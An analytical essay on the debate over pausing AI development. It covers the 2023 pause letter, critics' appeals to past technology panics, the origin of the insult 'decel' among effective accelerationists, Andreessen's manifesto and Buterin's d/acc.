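The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) said that the pause should be public and verifiable and should cover all the main developers. If they would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

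The request was narrower than much of the commentary implied. A week after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would apply to very few companies and leave existing products alone. They suggested defining "more powerful" by the amount of computation in a training run. They also admitted that the new regulators would take longer than six months to set up, and hoped a pause would build the political will to create them. Bengio gave a similar reason for signing in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He said he wanted to alert the public because companies were speeding up at the expense of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before they are certain of it.

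The signers were still not Luddites in the dictionary sense, since they were content to keep GPT-4 and looked forward to what the institute called a long "AI summer" of enjoying such systems. But ITIF's looser definition now covered people it had not covered in 2015.

The institute offered its own examples of things society had already paused: human cloning, changes to inheritable human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Its staff also cited recombinant DNA research. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some gene-splicing experiments, and the following year a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on rules for resuming them safely. These precedents show that scientists can stop, but they are weaker evidence that companies can, since no industry was competing to sell human cloning.

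### LeCun's printing press

Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that the big AI companies hardly responded to the letter, but plenty of other people did. Some of their objections were practical. Bailey (2023) argued in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* that people advance by trial and error and that a pause wouldn't work anyway. The Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's affiliate, warned that a pause would give China an advantage. *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023), a news story that ITIF reposted, described the center as an industry group backed by Google, Cisco and eBay.

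Other critics said people had always reacted like this. The Spectator Australia's *Elon Musk is wrong to call for a pause* (2023) attributed the letter to "hysteria, nothing more", part of a "moral panic" over ChatGPT, and traced the fear of machines taking jobs back to the printing press.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, relied much more on the example of the printing press. On 7 April he discussed the letter online with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. *On Pausing AI* (Thierer, 2023) recommended the event to readers. According to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun said the proposal smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", meaning a wish to keep people ignorant. He said the Catholic Church had resisted the press because it thought printing would destroy society, and that the Ottoman Empire had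 stopped it altogether and become an intellectual backwater.

LeCun said the Church predicted that printing would destroy society, then added, "And it did." By his account, the press led to Protestantism and a couple of hundred years of religious war, and also to the Enlightenment, modern science and democracy. His story therefore does not show that the Church's fears were exaggerated. He argues that the benefits were worth the harm. Most people alive today, who are descended from the survivors, would agree about printing. But his argument does not apply to the fear that AI might kill everyone, because no later generation would be there to benefit.

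LeCun also oversimplified the history. The Church was one of the early printers' best customers, and Rome did not issue its first general index of forbidden books until 1559. He returned to the Ottomans in a March 2024 interview, *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press*, and noted that the ban had covered only Arabic. Jewish refugees from Spain had set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul within decades of Gutenberg.

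Ng thought the Asilomar rules had been a good idea, because the biologists were working with monkey viruses and could plausibly have started an epidemic. He rejected the comparison with AI because he saw no realistic way for an AI system to escape and overpower people for decades, or perhaps centuries. This is a better argument than LeCun's, since it depends on what the technology can do rather than on how people felt about earlier technologies. But it also depends on Ng's forecast that human-level AI was 30 or 50 years away, which made a six-month pause look pointless. In 2026, that timetable looks much too slow.

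LeCun relied on a forecast too. He asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. Early cars had poor brakes and no belts, he said, and people added safety features as they learned what went wrong. He was willing to see products regulated, but not research. His position is close to Atkinson's "innovation principle" of 2016 and has the same weakness.

Few of these critics directly called the signers Luddites. That May, Maynard wrote that people often applied the label "Neo-Luddites" to anyone who favored a more measured approach, but gave no examples from the dispute over the letter.

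In June, SiliconANGLE (2023) paraphrased Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, as saying that with every new technology "the Luddites come out of the woodwork". In the matching passage of his essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen himself wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a "moral panic", though he conceded that many of these technologies had also led to bad outcomes. The letter's more respectable opponents seem to have preferred "panic", as ITIF had since 2016, while accelerationists online called the signers "decels".

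### The four stages of a "tech panic"

On 1 May, the Center for Data Innovation published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, in which Grady and Castro (2023) argued that fears about new technology follow a predictable cycle. They adapted the cycle from a 2015 ITIF report on privacy.

They called the first stage "Trusting Beginnings", when only inventors and specialists know about the tool and most people aren't worried. "Alarmists" cannot point to real misuse, so they imagine some, and the public knows too little to doubt them. In "Rising Panic", politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws, threatened industries join in, and journalists compete for the most frightening story until the cycle reaches "the height of hysteria". "Deflating Fears" begins when the public starts using the tool and likes it. Scandals still cause "micropanics", but fewer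 people listen. By "Moving On", the tool is ordinary, people laugh at the old fears, and the alarmists have found a newer technology to worry about.

Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images and music, in the stage of rising panic. The press release had a stronger headline, ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023). Grady and Castro advised policymakers to "hit pause" on any new law aimed at generative AI until the cycle reached its final stage. The center had earlier opposed a six-month pause on training, and the pause it proposed on legislation had no end date.

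Grady and Castro's main example is the printed book. Gutenberg was printing by the 1450s, but they date the start of the panic to about 1817, when the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge complained about the multitude of books, and its decline to the early twentieth century. A legislator who followed their advice to wait would have done so for some 450 years. They give no way to tell in advance how long a stage will last, so a fear that persists never counts as evidence against their theory.

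### Which scares they counted

The argument from past technology scares is that past fears of new technologies mostly proved exaggerated, and AI is a new technology, so today's fears about AI are probably exaggerated too.

It is reasonable to argue from past technology scares. Insurers similarly price a new driver's policy by looking at other new drivers. If people knew only that AI was new, the record of earlier fears would be the best available guide. The usefulness of that record depends on who chose the cases and whether people know anything more specific about AI.

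Grady and Castro examined printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures because each, like generative AI, has many uses, offers new kinds of content and makes content much cheaper. These technologies are good comparisons for worries about machine-written essays or the livelihoods of illustrators, but poor ones for the fear that people could lose control of AI. Grady and Castro quoted the institute's question about "nonhuman minds" that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and called it an echo of earlier panics, but nobody they quoted from those panics had feared that a technology would outsmart people.

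They also counted some very weak alarms, including a Heidelberg physician's 1927 claim that the jazz age was causing tooth decay and an 1878 *New York Times* article, surely a joke, that recommended a hemp rope for Thomas Edison. The jazz headlines came from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper clippings that Andreessen also recommended. People collect such clippings because they are funny, so they have little reason to include an early warning about asbestos. The collection can show that silly fears are common, but not what share of all fears were silly.

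Those who cite past technology scares did catch one critic in an error. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against the harms of social media, had claimed that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane. People who argue that AI is different should at least know how people reacted to earlier technologies.

Leaded petrol is missing from their list. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public slowly. The manufacturer suspended sales. A government committee examined drivers and garage workers for a few months and in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. Motorists then used leaded petrol for half a century. Researchers eventually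 showed that it damaged children's brains. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The leaded petrol scare had alarming headlines, hasty official action, a reassuring inquiry and decades of ordinary use. Anyone applying Grady and Castro's cycle in 1950 would have wrongly put it in the final stage. Asbestos took even longer. British factory inspectors reported its effects on workers in 1898, and Britain banned it in 1999.

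Two cases do not establish a rate either. The closest thing to a count from the other side is in the 2013 volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the European report that Maynard had cited against the Luddite Award. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four were clearly false. The science was still unsettled in many of the other 84, so they cannot all be counted as true alarms, but the result suggests that people declare alarms false too readily.

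Nobody has a complete list of past technology warnings, and the share that were right depends on which ones are counted. Almost all were wrong if every angry letter to a newspaper counts, but the share that were right must be higher among warnings from people with relevant expertise. On AI, though, the experts disagree, including Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award.

All warnings of human extinction have been wrong so far, but nobody would be left to record a correct one. A count of past false alarms is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

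### Harms that people prevented

Near the end of their report, Grady and Castro conceded that a risk may have been real even if the feared harm never came, because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". If so, some of the fears in their history were not exaggerated, and the harm was avoided because people acted on them.

Grady and Castro's own account of recorded music includes an example from 1942, when Petrillo's musicians' union stopped its members from making records because it thought records would destroy their jobs. They describe the fear as clearly unfounded, but they also report that the union ended the ban in return for royalties, so musicians were better protected than before. By 1942, talking pictures had already put most cinema orchestras out of work. Grady and Castro also mock the composer John Philip Sousa for predicting in a 1906 essay that singing would die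 out. In the same essay, he complained that record makers paid composers nothing, and Congress gave composers a royalty in 1909.

The scare over film gives less support to people alarmed about new technology. Herbert Samuel, the British home secretary, blamed cinema for juvenile delinquency in 1916, but in 1932 he told Parliament that it probably prevented more crime than it caused. It is much more likely that films had never caused much crime than that the stricter censorship introduced in between had reduced the crime they caused.

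When a feared disaster doesn't happen, often nobody can tell whether precautions prevented it or the danger was never very large. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little failed on New Year's Day. The repairs certainly fixed real faults, but countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble. Similarly, no epidemic followed the recombinant DNA rules, and biologists relaxed them as they learned more, which fits either explanation.

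### When five warnings in a hundred are right

Even if the historical argument is correct and most warnings about new technology are wrong, people should not necessarily ignore them. The decision also depends on how much people would give up by being cautious and how bad the harm would be.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 warnings are right, and that acting on any warning costs 1 unit and always averts the harm if there is one. Acting on all 100 costs 100 units and prevents 5 harms, so caution is worthwhile only if the average harm exceeds 20 units. In general, the harm has to exceed the cost of caution divided by the chance that the warning is right.

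A warning about vulgar novels probably fails this test, but one about poison in the air may pass easily. Someone can accept that 95 percent of scares are false and still want to act on a particular one, just as people insure houses that will almost certainly not burn down.

The threshold also falls if an investigation can rule out some of the false warnings. Suppose it eliminates 75 of them and none of the true ones. Five of the remaining 25 warnings, or one in five, are then right, and caution is worthwhile for any harm above 5 units. Calling all the warnings a panic discourages people from investigating them.

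Defenders of the historical argument have two good replies, both of which weaken the case for caution. Caution may have greater downsides than it seems to, and it may fail to prevent the harm.

| Cost of caution | Share of the harm it averts | Caution pays if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | All | 20 units |
| 1 unit | Half | 40 units |
| 3 units | All | 60 units |
| 3 units | Half | 120 units |
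| 3 units | One tenth | 600 units |

The harm done by delaying an invention is easy to miss because nobody can point to the people the invention would have helped. In *AI*, a July 2026 Cato Institute podcast, John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said vague fears had held back nuclear power for a generation, leaving the world with expensive electricity and a climate problem. He also said opposition to genetically modified crops had kept vitamin-enriched rice from poor children. He is largely right about nuclear power, since coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have, although high building costs also held nuclear power back.

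Other estimates of the cost are less convincing. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* blames digital regulation for France and Germany growing at a quarter of the rate of the United States and China. But those countries also differ in population growth, energy prices and many other ways, and China was catching up from a far lower income.

Restrictions held back nuclear power and modified crops for decades, whereas the institute asked for a six-month pause. Ng argued that even a short delay would do a lot of harm, because a model better than GPT-4 would help people in education and health care. The delay would do real but limited harm, unless the pause became permanent, as temporary restrictions sometimes do.

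It is harder to say whether a pause would have averted anything. Ng thought it was unworkable because so many companies and countries were competing. The institute's staff replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it might also have been too short to make anything safe. Grady and Castro pointed out that Musk had started a rival AI company within a month of the letter, which gave little reason to expect that developers would hold back. No general pause took place, and The Decoder later reported that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. This shows how hard a pause is to arrange, but it leaves open what one would have achieved.

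People can also abuse this arithmetic to argue for caution. If the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to justify any precaution, and anyone could stop any invention by imagining a way for it to end the world. People who warn about AI therefore need to explain how the harm would come about and why it is likely enough to matter. Ng was right to ask for this, whether or not his forecast is correct.

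### The steam engine in 2026

The argument from past technology scares was still in use three years after the letter. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026, LeCun applied the printing press comparison to American limits on how the AI company Anthropic could distribute its most advanced models, TechCentral.ie reported. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accuses companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. The comparison works better here than it did in 2023, because this dispute is partly about who may have access to a technology that spreads knowledge. LeCun also accepted safety rules, as long as they did not block the spread of knowledge.

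In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's statement *We Must Act Now* (2026), issued on 13 July, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. According to Grady and Castro's theory, familiarity should have been calming people down by then, since ChatGPT had been in public use for more than three and a half years.

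Cochrane was answering this statement on the podcast. He said people could have worried about the monks when Gutenberg invented movable type, and about the men who drove horse wagons when the steam engine came. Both groups "found other things to do", he said, and so did the farmers after the tractor. He also said that 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900. It was nearer 40 percent of workers, but most of those jobs did disappear without causing permanent mass unemployment.

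Cochrane acknowledged that skilled weavers in early nineteenth-century Britain lost wages to the automated looms, even as the textile industry created many more jobs. His claim is about the whole economy over a long period, and the record supports it at that scale.

Unlike their horses, wagon drivers could move to work that steam engines could not do. The economist Wassily Leontief made this comparison in the 1980s. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Whether workers are now in the position of the drivers or the horses depends on whether AI can also do the new jobs it creates. We can't tell from earlier machines, because none of them could do most kinds of work. It also matters how quickly AI replaces work, since farm work shrank over several generations.

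Cochrane's better evidence came from current data. He said unemployment was 4.1 percent and AI had barely shown up in the statistics on jobs or productivity, so governments could wait and respond to problems as they appeared. That is a reason for patience about employment, but it would weaken if the figures changed.

He also listed failed alarms, including overpopulation, exhausted resources and "climate catastrophe". Climate change does not belong on that list, since the world has warmed by more than a degree and is still warming. The famines that some writers predicted in the 1960s mostly did not happen, partly because plant breeders who feared them developed better wheat and rice.

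Cochrane had earlier argued that commentators never correctly foresee what a technology will do to society, a claim Sooran discusses in *Cochrane's Law*. The claim is an equally good reason to distrust detailed plans for managing AI and confident promises that everyone will find other things to do.

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that James Watt could not have steered the steam engine toward creating jobs, because in 1765 he could not have predicted how people would use it. Smith granted that AI might eventually destroy many jobs, but he doubted that anyone could know in advance which way to steer it.

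Others reused the word "panic". After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on AI and employment, the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Comes to Sacramento* mocked it as a plan for 14 task forces. Much of the order called for research, reviews and a dashboard of employment figures. It is odd to call gathering information a panic, particularly when the critics themselves complain that nobody knows what AI will do.

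Besides fearing for their jobs, people feared that steam boilers would explode, and they were right. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article that opens with California's failed AI safety bill of 2024, draws lessons about regulation from the Industrial Revolution. Exploding boilers killed more than two thousand people on American steamboats before Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852. Cochrane could fairly count the law as a success for fixing problems as they appear, though it came after decades of deaths. Fixing the problem afterward was possible because each explosion destroyed one boat, and everyone else could learn from it.

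## "Decel", the accelerationists' word for people who want to slow AI

Members of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, called the pause letter's signers "decels", a word they were already using before the letter appeared. The online movement began in 2022 and wants AI and other technology to develop as fast as possible. "Decel" fits its targets better than "Luddite" does, because many of them do want AI to slow down. Accelerationists therefore have to show that slowing down is wrong, and in October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen tried to do so by arguing that slowing AI kills people.

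### A joke about effective altruism

A physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. He later admitted the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly message, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history of the movement in The New Atlantis. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded an AI hardware company. The movement's other founder posted as "Bayeslord". A third member, Zestular, published its first long definition on 31 May 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*.

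The name mocks effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Many effective altruists had come to see dangerous AI as one of the world's most urgent problems. Verdon explained the joke to Andreessen in a Twitter conversation early in 2023, transcribed by diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that he and his friends bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and decided to troll them. More seriously, he also wanted to spread a culture that was hopeful about building things, because talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI risk, and he had heard of suicides.

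That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out their beliefs in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They began with the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and disperse energy. They took this to mean that the universe favors life, then intelligence, then companies and civilizations that use more and more energy. They called capitalism a form of intelligence and said that people should follow the "will of the universe". They had no particular loyalty to biological life, and expected consciousness to move into machines to reach the stars.

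The philosopher Émile Torres objects in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that England's theory is speculative and that England never extended it to economics. Even if the theory is true, it doesn't establish what people should want. A reader commenting on the founders' notes made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nitrogen in her body will be useful to the ecosystem.

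The founders' other main argument, which doesn't depend on the physics, is based on a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher. They summarized it as saying that the average fitness of a population improves in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. Applied to companies and products, this means that people should try many different things and let the good ones spread. On this view, regulators slow improvement by reducing variety. This is a reasonable case for competition between companies, because when one fails its rivals carry on. But selection works by eliminating the less fit, so it can't improve a population that has no survivors. Verdon told Andreessen that more variance meant "more potential for downside, sure", but also more potential for upside, and he did not discuss a downside that kills everyone.

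Bayeslord's worry was political. He had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, as recommending "a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government". Bostrom had argued that humanity might need something of the kind if technology ever let small groups cause mass destruction, but he stopped short of recommending it. Still, Bayeslord was right to ask about monitoring, because anyone who wants governments to enforce limits on AI has to say who will monitor the computers and who will oversee the people doing it.

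### How the word is formed

The full word, "decelerationist", is older than the movement. A dictionary entry for it quotes a 2014 book on Occupy Wall Street, in which Jason Adams applied the word to people who wanted to slow the pace of technology and the economy through local democracy. Adams said they followed writers including Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites.

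In their notes of July 2022, the founders argue against "proponents of deceleration" but do not use the word "decel". The earliest firmly dated use is in the conversation with Andreessen, whose transcript is dated 3 March 2023, nineteen days before the pause letter. Verdon said there was so much pessimism that "we call it 'decel psyop'" (a psyop is a military propaganda operation), so his friends must have been using the word for some time.

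"Decel" also sounds like "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", the name of an online subculture of men who resent women for not sleeping with them. legost.in's *decel*, which draws on Wiktionary, says that "incel" either influenced the word or was blended into it, and Torres presumes that accelerationists intended the pun. Accelerationists also added "-cel" to words that don't contain those letters, which suggests that the resemblance is more than an accident of shortening "deceleration". Verdon said "doomercel" in the same conversation, and Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, lists "safetycels" among the labels in use by late 2023. Internet users had been making new insults with "-cel" since the late 2010s, according to the dictionary entry *"-cel" meaning in English*.

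The pun on "incel" presents wanting to slow AI as a character flaw. An incel, in the stereotype, resents other people for having what he can't get, and Verdon portrayed decels in much the same way. He said they "aren't builders" and wanted everything to slow down so that they could decide how to divide a limited pie. Another speaker asked whether anyone could name something useful made by a rationalist, a member of the online community where much of the worry about AI began, and Bayeslord suggested a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction.

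Yoshua Bengio, who had helped invent the methods behind ChatGPT, signed the pause letter before the end of the month. His support for a pause contradicted Verdon's recent claim that only people who build nothing want to slow AI.

Verdon's claim about control is harder to dismiss, because enforcing a slowdown takes power. But he went on to say that slowing things down and seeking control "are the same goal". A city that lowers the speed limit outside a school gains more control over drivers, but it usually does so to protect children.

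### From Twitter to the dictionary

In October 2023, the economics writer Noah Smith brought the word to a wider readership with *Don't be a decel*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He applied it to opponents of Covid vaccines and solar power, and called the anti-nuclear campaign of the 1970s perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times. He wrote that most decels would not describe themselves that way, but that their attitudes "end up working in that direction".

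Smith was defining decels by their effects, as Robert Atkinson had done when he gave Elon Musk a Luddite Award while denying that Musk was a Luddite. Smith had excellent evidence on vaccines, because millions of people had taken them and death rates had fallen. He then added "the pushback against AI" to the list, though no such evidence existed for AI. He attributed the fear of extinction to a few online "rationalists", but a reader pointed out in the comments that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that May saying AI posed a risk of extinction.

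The next month OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many accelerationists assumed the board had wanted to slow AI down. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, collected the reactions for Fortune. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and shared a message telling "doomer people" that polite company would now expel them. Verdon wrote that effective altruists had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised founders to choose boards friendly to e/acc.

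Altman was back within a week. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. The company's new board had commissioned the review, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also said the problem was his honesty with the board. The accelerationists' anger seems to have rested on a mistaken belief that the board was trying to slow AI development.

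The posts Lichtenberg quoted used "doomer", and journalists explaining the crisis introduced many readers to "decel". Wiktionary's entry for *decel* quotes a Slate article of 20 November that counted effective altruists among the "decels". TechCrunch used the word the same day and gave Musk and the other signers of the pause letter as examples. It explained that decels still favored building AI and "just want to be more careful about it".

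Cambridge Dictionary's blog post *New words* (29 July 2024) defined a decel as someone who expects serious harm from the speed at which AI and other new technologies are advancing, and who wants people to slow them on purpose. It used the TechCrunch passage as its example. The definition includes the decel's reason but leaves out the contempt in the word. Bengio could accept it as a description of himself, but most of Smith's anti-vaccine campaigners could not, because they objected to what they thought was in the vaccine.

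### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023, a month before the OpenAI crisis. Its roughly 5,200 words are mostly short statements of belief, about 108 of them by the count in an encyclopedia entry, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He named Verdon, as "Beff Jezos", among the "patron saints" of his outlook. In a conversation earlier that year, he had told Verdon that the main problem since the 1970s was stagnation, and that society needed to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". When he asked whether that was e/acc, Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

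In a section near the end of the manifesto headed "The Enemy", Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and described a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". He thought people had carried it on under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also named "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as the enemy. That line is one of the few that the artist Ben Grosser left visible in *Techno Optimist Manifesto Andreessen redacted by Grosser v1*, along with many uses of the word "investments" from the legal notice at the bottom of the page.

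The distinction between bad ideas and bad people is hard to maintain, because Andreessen also wrote in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder", which only a person can commit. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among his examples of deaths that AI could prevent. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

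Responding to Andreessen, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end. 404 Media's reporter wrote that Andreessen was "fighting a strawman", and expected to be called a "decel" for saying so. Fortune's second question is the important one, and the first is weaker than it looks. The pause letter did not mention medical AI, but it covered general-purpose models that are useful to doctors and scientists, so slowing those models would probably have slowed some medical work.

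### When delay costs lives

Suppose AI will one day prevent a steady number of deaths each year. If a slowdown delays the whole benefit by six months, about half that number of people will die who would otherwise have lived. Those deaths are a real downside of caution, to be weighed against any reduction in the chance that AI kills people.

Let B be the number of deaths AI would prevent each year, T the length of the delay in years, N the number of people alive, and r the amount by which the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. A delay costs lives on balance only if

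B × T > r × N

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. The table shows two cases, in which AI would prevent a tenth or half of those deaths. Even a tenth is generous compared with Andreessen's examples, since road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Length of delay | Deaths caused by the delay | The delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than |
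|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 6 months | 3 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 30 million | 6 months | 15 million | 0.19 percentage points |
| 6 million | 10 years | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| 30 million | 10 years | 300 million | 3.75 percentage points |

In a large survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 percent. Nobody knows how to measure such a probability, so the answers are guesses. If 5 percent is roughly right, the six-month pause in the first row needed to remove less than a hundredth of the danger to be worth 3 million lives. The ten-year pause in the last row would need to remove three quarters of it, which is a lot to expect.

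Andreessen could therefore be right about a long delay, but his claim covers "any" slowdown. To defend it, he has to show that no slowdown, however short or well planned, would lower the risk by even a few hundredths of a percentage point.

He could do this by showing that the risk is practically zero. Verdon has put the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at "zero or near zero", as Torres reports. It isn't clear that he counted human extinction as such a catastrophe, since Torres also quotes him as wanting to minimize the risk to "life itself, as a whole", which could survive in machines after humans had gone. Andreessen does care about humans, and in the manifesto he called the combination of technology and markets possibly "the most pro-human thing there is". He argued against the danger in an essay of June 2023, writing that AI has no goals of its own and will no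 more come alive than a toaster will. But a chess program can win without being alive, and Russell and others who worry about extinction do not think that a machine must be alive to be dangerous.

Andreessen could also defend "any" by arguing that delay never helps. Researchers might waste the time, or a less careful developer might take the lead, in which case r would be zero or negative. This is his best defense, because it works even if AI is very dangerous. Someone certain that AI would kill everyone no matter what people did would have to agree with him that a pause saves no lives.

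The table gives curing an 85-year-old the same weight as the death of a child, which makes delay look worse than it would if the table counted years of life. If AI could stop people from aging, though, counting years would make delay look worse than the table does. The table also leaves out everyone not yet born, so the comparison doesn't depend on predicting effects on future generations. Including them would make the case for caution far stronger, but only for readers who think we can predict effects so far ahead.

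Even when a delay does lead to deaths, "murder" is the wrong word. Drug regulators require trials before a company may sell a medicine, and if the medicine works, patients die while they wait. In the early 1960s, the American official Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. If it had been safe, her caution would have deprived patients of a useful sedative, but nobody would have called that an assault on them. Andreessen held people who slow AI responsible for every death it might have prevented, but he did not apply the same principle to people who hurry AI, which would make them responsible for every death it causes.

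### Replies that refused the choice

In *Effective obfuscation*, written for Citation Needed after the OpenAI crisis, the technology critic Molly White rejected both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a thin philosophical cover for "the industry's same old impulses". She argued that effective altruists could justify taking a lucrative job at a harmful company because they would give the money away, while accelerationists could justify almost anything that made technology companies grow. She found it suspicious that these philosophies kept making their followers rich, and asked where the billionaires were who had adopted one and decided that their own fortunes were indefensible.

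Verdon sells AI hardware and Andreessen invests in AI companies, so White had reason to be suspicious. But their financial interest does not make the argument about lives wrong, and White did not examine that argument. Her main complaint was that both camps assumed extremely powerful AI was close, and that arguing about it distracted people from existing harms, such as biased algorithms, badly paid data workers and artists losing their rights. That assumption looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did when she wrote. The harms she listed are still real, and a person who wants governments to deal with them may have no view about how fast AI should go.

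The subtitle of Cory Doctorow's *The real AI fight* (2023) similarly describes effective altruism and accelerationism as "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid". Torres imagined a map of ideologies five feet wide, with the two movements about an inch apart and the researchers who study AI's present harms some three feet away. Both movements want humanity or its successors to settle the galaxy, and they disagree mainly about how likely AI is to prevent it. They are close in philosophy but not in policy, because the disagreement about risk matters more than the shared interest in space to a government deciding whether to restrict the next model.

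Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed with the accelerationists that there are "very high costs to delaying" most technology, and with their opponents that AI is fundamentally different and deserves unusual care. He proposed speeding up the kinds of technology that protect people, rather than choosing one speed for all technology. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

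A later essay by Buterin, which ChainCatcher reposted, illustrates the idea with an imaginary epidemic five times as severe as Covid. Strong air filtration has already slowed the spread, and one further measure brings the average number of people each patient infects below one. The outbreak then shrinks and does no serious harm, and the authorities do not have to find and stop whoever released the germ or lock anyone in their homes. Buterin therefore expects defense to reduce the need for the surveillance that Bayeslord feared. Unchained quotes Buterin's complaint that both camps had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

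People who agreed on little else liked the essay. The interviewer Rob Wiblin said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, that it had won praise from both sides, which was rare. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that it combined ideas that people often think are in tension.

Part of its appeal may be that it puts off the hardest question. Air filters are plainly defensive, but an AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Buterin's method also depends on having time to build the defenses, and very capable AI might arrive before they are ready. He recognized this, and in the later essay, from January 2025, he wrote that if milder measures proved insufficient, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.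 His position suggests that a person can want to speed up work on filters and vaccines and still be willing to slow AI in an emergency.

One blogger who had been called a decel wrote in *e/acc towards what?* that critics of accelerationism are asking where everyone is going, but accelerationists assume these critics want less acceleration.

### How "decel" differs from "Luddite"

"Luddite" brings to mind a story in which workers fight a machine and lose. A speaker can use the word to suggest that the outcome is already known, and a target can reply that the story doesn't fit, as Leighton did for the printers at Wapping. "Decel" has no such history, so a target can't answer it by explaining what really happened in Nottingham. It also doesn't imply that the decels will fail, and Verdon seems to have feared that they would win.

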